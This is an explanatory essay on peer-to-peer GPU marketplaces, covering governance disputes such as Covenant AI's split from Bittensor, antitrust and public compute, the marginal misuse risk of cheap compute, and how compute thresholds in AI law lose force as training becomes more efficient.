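If peer-to-peer GPU networks did take power from the large providers, somebody would still have to run them. Lin and Zhang's design for a peer-to-peer inference market separates owning the GPUs from three other jobs: keeping the records, judging whether hosts did the work honestly, and releasing the hosts' pay. One operator would do all three jobs at first and hand them over one at a time.

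Until then, the operator would have considerable power over hosts. If it judged a host unfairly, it could take the income it had held back, which is a week's worth in Lin and Zhang's example. Lin and Zhang include some protection, though the operator would still decide who had failed. The operator signs the terms of each job in advance, and both sides sign a receipt for the result. Anyone can also recheck the random choice of jobs to audit, so the operator can't secretly audit only the hosts it dislikes.

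On Vast.ai, one company sets the commission and ranks the offers. Large hosts may also have some power. The site has more than 1,000 hosts, but in mid-November 2026 it had only four offers for an H100 SXM. A host that withdrew one of them would have noticeably reduced customers' choice, and they couldn't have found out the host's name.

Token networks often let token holders make decisions. Akash's token holders, for example, approved the new hardware subsidy. Votes or influence that depend on tokens favour large holders. Gonka reserves a fifth of its coins for the founding team. On Bittensor, the network used for the Covenant run, one company, Yuma, has $200 million of tokens committed, according to Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*. Yuma belongs to Digital Currency Group, a large cryptocurrency investor.

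### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

Bittensor consists of separate projects called subnets, each with an owner and its own "alpha" token. The network regularly issues new tokens, called emissions, to reward the people working on it. Investors change a subnet's share of emissions by buying or selling its alpha tokens. Covenant AI ran three subnets: Templar for training models from scratch, Basilica for renting compute, and Grail for the later stages of training.

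Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced on 9 April 2026 that the company was leaving Bittensor, about a month after it published the Covenant-72B results. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes Dare as writing that the promise of a network without a single controller "is a lie". Three people jointly held the keys for approving upgrades to Bittensor, but Dare claimed that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled this "triumvirate" and made changes whenever he chose.

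Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant. He said Steeves had suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets, removed its power to moderate its own community channels, declared its infrastructure obsolete without consulting it, and put economic pressure on it with large, visible token sales at moments of conflict.

Steeves answered each of these the next day, as reported in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He wrote that he could not suspend emissions. He said he had sold some alpha tokens because Covenant's three subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all their rewards, and that his sales had affected emissions just as anyone else's would. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he described as "genuine, honest criticism", but said that he had never removed Dare's moderator role and that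 Dare had closed the channels himself. He said he didn't know what the infrastructure complaint referred to. He also said the token sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and that someone in his position couldn't sell without being noticed.

He didn't respond to the larger accusation, that he controlled the triumvirate.

Covenant's token sales made many people doubt Dare's motives. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports that within hours of the announcement, Dare sold subnet tokens for about 37,000 TAO, Bittensor's main coin, worth roughly $10 million. *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit*, an article on the cryptocurrency site yellow.com, instead says Covenant sold 37,000 TAO on the open market. The difference matters because swapping subnet tokens for TAO mainly hurts investors in those subnets. TAO itself fell from $338 to $285 in two hours and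 later to about $262, a total drop of 22%. TAO Daily reports that subnet tokens lost more than $300 million in value, and that loss fell on miners and investors who had no part in the dispute.

The owner of another subnet, who goes by Fish, defended Steeves. He said Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail, given them to Dare, found developers for him and donated startup money. Fish considered Dare's reaction to the token sales wildly out of proportion. But he put those sales at about 5% of Steeves's holdings, which seems inconsistent with Steeves's figure of "less than 1%" unless the two were measuring against different totals.

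Fish's account makes Dare look ungrateful, but it also supports part of his argument. Steeves had created, funded and given away two of the three subnets belonging to the network's best-known developer, and still held enough of their tokens for his trades to matter. He could be truthful in saying that he had no special privileges, but a large holder doesn't need them to reduce a project's income on a network where token trades determine who gets paid. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) similarly concludes that if a co-founder could squeeze the most prominent subnet operator, the governance system announced in February was "thinner than advertised".

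Dare also had power that others couldn't easily remove. According to TAO Daily, the network had no way to change a subnet's owner, and Steeves complained that Covenant could therefore keep collecting 18% of its subnets' emissions after leaving.

Steeves's remedy was a rule he called "conviction". People who want to own a subnet lock up its tokens for months or years, and their score depends on how many they lock and for how long. Bittensor would first make locking optional, then use it to decide the ownership of Covenant's three subnets, and later extend it to other mature ones. TAO Daily reports that the score peaks halfway through the lock, so that nobody can seize a subnet overnight, but BlockEden.xyz reports that it starts at its highest and declines. According to Index.vn, Steeves said that locked stake was among the last things Dare completed before leaving the Opentensor Foundation,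 Bittensor's development body, and that his own "real error" was failing to introduce it sooner.

The rule makes it harder for an owner to leave suddenly, but it may not spread control. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Conviction Mechanism* (2026) points out that founders and early insiders who hold the most tokens can also lock them the longest. If the score is the number of tokens multiplied by time, a founder who locks 100,000 tokens for a year scores as much as a miner who locks 1,000 for 100 years.

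Steeves also promised to give up formal control. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* (Const is Steeves's nickname) describes a May 2026 plan to move decisions onto the blockchain that summer and then dissolve the foundation. By then, a single new organisation, Latent 11, had taken over responsibility for the core code. Dissolving the foundation would remove one centre of control but wouldn't change who owns the tokens.

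At least 70 participants in the Covenant run had contributed GPUs, but this gave them no say in the dispute between two men. Covenant kept its people and methods. The model had been published openly, so anyone could still download it, and this protected the work better than the network's governance did.

### Neoclouds, antitrust and public compute

Neoclouds do more than peer-to-peer markets to hold down rental prices because they are much larger. CoreWeave alone has perhaps 65 times as much compute as Vast.ai would have if all its cards were H100s. Neoclouds also give customers refused by one provider another place to rent, if they can sign a large enough contract. But neoclouds may widen the leading developers' lead in capability, since OpenAI and Anthropic are among the customers best able to pay for huge clusters. Having more providers to choose from makes those developers less dependent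 on any one cloud company and probably strengthens them.

Antitrust authorities can address problems that a rival's low prices can't. They could block a merger between cloud companies, stop a provider from tying its chips to its other services, or challenge a deal that keeps competitors from getting GPUs. But they can't produce more GPUs during a shortage, and large cases take years. American law also generally lets a company that became dominant lawfully charge high prices, and outspending everyone else on research is legal. So antitrust is better suited to keeping markets open than to closing a gap in capability.

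Public compute is the most likely of the three to create a new developer, if a government concentrates it. India's scheme has more than 38,000 GPUs, many of them weaker than H100s and spread across companies. If they were all H100s in one cluster, running them for 100 days at 30% of peak speed would give about 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used. The country would still need the researchers and experiments that make such a run worthwhile. Dividing the same GPUs among hundreds of applicants widens access but gives none of them a chance at the frontier, so a government has to trade off the two goals. Its officials would also decide who gets the compute, which would shift some of the power to refuse access from companies to the state.

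## Whether wider access to modest compute raises the risk of misuse

Giving more people compute means giving it to some who want to do harm. But a fraudster could already rent a GPU from Amazon, buy a gaming card or download a finished model, so the marketplaces are responsible only for the harm they add. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, recommend judging community-run AI by this "marginal risk". As a formula, it is

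(p₁ − p₀) × harm

where p₁ is the chance that somebody causes the harm when the markets exist, and p₀ the chance without them. Nobody has good estimates of either, but the size of the job is a rough guide to the difference. If a job is small enough to do at home, the markets add almost nothing. They also add almost nothing if it is too big for them. They matter most for jobs between those sizes.

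### Training a dangerous model from scratch

Vast.ai, io.net and Akash together could not supply enough compute to train a model that matches the frontier, even if they gave one customer all their GPUs for 100 days. Anyone with the money for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would do better to rent a cluster from a neocloud.

Pooling home computers achieves much less. *Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained over the internet in 40 days. It has 8.6 billion parameters and learned from 500 billion tokens, so the run took

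6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

or about 1/19 of what Covenant-72B used.

Someone with bad intentions has little reason to organise a distributed training project like Covenant-72B, because much better models that did not require a GPU marketplace are free to download. Training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*), about 80 times as much as Covenant-72B. The Marin project, which did not require a marketplace either, is also making its code, experiments and training logs public. Open Athena expected the main stage of Marin's 535-billion-parameter run to finish on 1 December 2026.

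Small specialised models may be an exception. A US executive order in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report most training runs only above 10²⁶ FLOP, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Covenant-72B, a text model trained on scattered GPUs, used nearly five times the lower figure, so such GPUs can supply that much compute. A single modest cluster at a neocloud can too, so the marketplaces still add little. Data and biological expertise are probably scarcer than compute.

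### Adapting an open-weight model

A malicious user could instead train an open-weight model further, for example to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Compute is hardly an obstacle, because fine-tuning a small model can cost about $2 on Akash and $5 on Amazon, and a gaming card can do a similar job at home. Saving $3 by using Akash won't affect whether anybody misuses a model.

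Bigger models need more hardware. Fine-tuning every parameter of a 671-billion-parameter model, at 16 bytes each, takes 10.7 terabytes of memory, the capacity of 134 H100s. Methods such as LoRA need far less memory.

Marketplace supply could matter more for reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of compute but suits scattered machines. Kryś and colleagues expect this to help spread advanced capabilities. The evidence so far is weak. In tests they cite, INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect trained this way, seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though scattered training may not have been the cause.

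Rules based on compute can't do much about small fine-tuning jobs. The strictest proposal Rahman discusses, by Scher and colleagues, would ban fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP, about 140,000 times what the $2 job uses. The developer's decision to release the parameters affects the risk of misuse far more than anything a GPU marketplace does afterwards.

### Running a model at scale

The compute needed to run a model grows with the amount of work. One copy of DeepSeek-R1 takes 16 H100s. A criminal operation that wanted a thousand copies would need 16,000, probably more than all three marketplaces have. But smaller models fit on gaming cards, which the marketplaces have in large numbers, and separate copies don't need to communicate. Of the three activities, running models is probably where the marketplaces add the most risk.

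Kryś and colleagues argue that releasing a model's parameters doesn't by itself spread its capabilities on a large scale, because running many copies still takes specialised hardware that most people can't afford. That hardware usually sits in large clusters, where a government or cloud company can intervene. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that this may be changing, since many small deployments, each too small to notice, could together use as much compute as one large one.

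The risk a marketplace adds also depends on what its users would otherwise use. *Beyond Training* notes that a model on someone's own computer, with no network supervising it, has "no shared monitoring substrate at all". A decentralized network at least offers something to monitor. So a fraudster who moves to a marketplace may become harder to notice if they previously used Amazon, but easier if they used a home computer.

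Kryś and colleagues also think that schemes to verify customers and monitor what they run are developing too slowly.

Vast.ai can close a customer's account, just as Amazon can. In a fully peer-to-peer network, nobody could do that. Kryś and colleagues call this the "no off-switch" problem. No training network was fully peer-to-peer by mid-2025, and the training run for Covenant-72B still relied on a company to organise it and on Cloudflare to store the results.

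### Why the law looks for large clusters

Several AI laws use training compute to decide which developers or models to regulate. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which proposes a way to train models on small machines, repeats four reasons from earlier research why compute suits this purpose: it is detectable, it is quantifiable, it is excludable (a supplier can refuse to provide it), and only a few companies make the chips. The largest training runs need well over 100 megawatts, which Kryś and colleagues compare to the electricity use of about 80,000 households. A government can find a site that uses this much power from satellite images or grid records.

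Peer-to-peer markets leave chipmaking as concentrated as before. Scattered training mainly threatens detectability, because no satellite will notice eight GPUs in an office.

The table sets Covenant-72B, the largest pooled run up to March 2026, against the thresholds that Rahman lists.

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | Covenant-72B's share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reporting, with fines of up to $1 million | 0.5% |
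| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Safety evaluations, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave | 5% |
| Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | A ban on training | 48% |

If the compute used in the largest pooled run kept growing fivefold a year, it would pass the EU's threshold in early 2028 and California's in mid-2029. Passing either threshold is legal but creates duties for the developer, wherever the GPUs are. Covenant AI organised its run and published the results, so a regulator would have known whom to contact. A network with no organiser might have nobody to carry out these duties, such as writing the safety report.

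The thresholds can also miss capable models trained in ordinary data centres, since most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on California's 10²⁶ threshold alone could leave out some capable models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers.

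Another option is to measure what models can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed voluntary limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Kaplan is willing to share such measurements, but points out that how well a model predicts text doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of their skill at coding and science.

The state laws may change. California's requires companies to disclose their safety practices and lets government bodies check the claims, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues for strengthening this approach. New York and Illinois now have frontier-AI laws too (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). But a draft federal bill would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, June 2026).

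### How quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper

A threshold loses force as developers learn to do more with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 test scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to give each model a single capability score, C. They then related C to the model's training compute, F:

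C = k × ln F + b

Here k shows how much extra compute improves a model, and b shows how good the training methods are. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a generation differ in size but share the same methods and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

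e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

A 10²⁶ FLOP run uses about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. If the requirement keeps falling sixfold a year, a run the size of Covenant-72B could produce an equally capable model after

ln 200 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 3 years

By the end of 2029, about 20 small firms with a server each might be able to reproduce whatever a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can do in late 2026, whether useful or harmful. If pooled runs also grew fivefold a year, the delay would be only about 19 months.

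The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because the three LLaMA generations give quite different values of k.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Where the figure comes from | Time to close a 200-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (no fall) | Lowest estimate | Never |
| 3× | Lowest estimate, using the models with the best methods | 4.8 years |
| 6× | Central estimate | 3.0 years |
| 9× | Central estimate, using the models with the best methods | 2.4 years |
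| 50× | Highest estimate | 1.4 years |

The calculation also assumes that progress is equally fast at every scale. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this. If new methods help a 10²⁶ FLOP run more than a 10²³ FLOP run, small developers will take longer to catch up.

A bigger problem is that the people doing the pooled training need access to the methods, and frontier developers keep many of theirs private. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from six years of better public datasets is only about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the gap would take 13 years to close. This estimate is too pessimistic because it leaves out public improvements other than better data, but it shows how much the three-year figure depends on private methods becoming public.

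McCandlish expects that progress in training methods may also speed up as AI takes over more of the research. An open-weight release could give people with modest compute access to a model at any time, because they wouldn't need to train it themselves.

Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to danger. Ho and colleagues think theirs lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and a model that scores well on those won't necessarily help anyone do dangerous laboratory work.

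The marketplaces themselves contribute little to this trend. Suppose, generously, that one sold training compute at 60% below Amazon's price, with no loss of speed or quality. A fixed budget would then buy 2.5 times as much compute, equivalent to about six months of progress at a sixfold yearly rate. Measured against the price that neocloud customers already pay, the time gained would be almost zero.

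### Whether scattered training defeats the rules

In March 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported that governments should still be able to track who was training frontier models. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two specialists in compute governance, told the magazine that only around a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity to train one, even if they combined several sites. A government could monitor those companies' chip purchases.

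That argument has held up well, since ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. The article also predicted that distant sites would need huge fibre-optic cables, which would be easy to spot, but Covenant-72B's participants communicated over the ordinary internet. The article did expect reinforcement learning to be an exception, because it needs less communication.

Kryś and colleagues, writing in July 2025, were more worried, particularly about "decentralised" training, in which a community supplies the compute and nobody is in charge. They distinguish this from "distributed" training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites. When Google trains a model across several data centres, regulators still know whom to deal with. Decentralised training puts more pressure on the assumptions behind compute governance, because there may be nobody to hold responsible and no way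 to stop the run.

They still expect compute to matter, because decentralised training needs at least as many chips as centralised training, so export controls keep their value. They also say that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised training stays well behind the frontier and defences improve. So far it has stayed well behind. Startups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025 and aimed to match o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, by the end of the year. In March 2026, Covenant-72B still fell far short of o3.

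Epoch AI concludes that pooled training limits which models governments can regulate if enforcement depends on finding large data centres. A model small enough to train on a pooled network could escape regulation. The largest pooled run is still far below the compute thresholds in EU and California law, but Epoch estimates that a network as powerful as Folding@home could reach twice the EU threshold, and one with Bitcoin's funding could reach 30 times California's.

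Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a simulation to argue that a determined developer could already exceed every existing threshold with scattered hardware. Doing so would cost much more than using an ordinary cluster, and reaching California's threshold would cost billions of dollars, so the threat comes from rich companies or states and hardly at all from people renting GPUs on Vast.ai. The simulation relies on experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model, so its results for thousands of machines are uncertain. Rahman proposes remedies including a register of who owns AI chips, programmes for whistleblowers, and inspections. The register would cover data-centre hosts much more easily than people with gaming cards.

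Some people doubt that governments can control compute at all. Mueller, whose view is discussed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers everywhere. The BlockTrain paper presents weakening control over compute as an advantage, because it would let networks of smaller participants train capable models.

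Regulators may find the falling compute requirement harder to deal with than scattered training. backslashN points to Plan A, a proposal that would let researchers publish better training methods because governments would be monitoring every cluster big enough to use them. That reasoning fails if the methods become efficient enough to run on unmonitored clusters. The problem would exist even if every peer-to-peer marketplace closed.

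### What defenders gain

Cheap GPUs also help people prevent harm by letting them test open-weight models for dangerous behaviour, train software to detect fraud, or study how models work internally. Ziosi and colleagues say that California needs more capacity to evaluate AI systems, and outside evaluators need compute.

Cheaper compute may help defenders more than attackers. A profitable criminal can afford Amazon's prices, while most of the researchers in the Brown University survey had no budget for cloud computing. But defenders have to follow rules that criminals ignore. A hospital, for example, can't send patient records to an unknown host to test a security tool.

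Restricting compute is also risky, because it leaves the most capable systems with a few companies and governments that could misuse them. Kryś and colleagues list protection against this as a benefit of decentralised AI, and add that hospitals or carmakers could help train a shared model without handing over their private data.

They also call for more research on making society resilient to AI misuse. By the sixfold estimate, when a dangerous capability first appears in a 10²⁶ FLOP model, banks, hospitals and software companies may have about three years to prepare before a run the size of Covenant-72B can reproduce it. They will have less time if somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model first.
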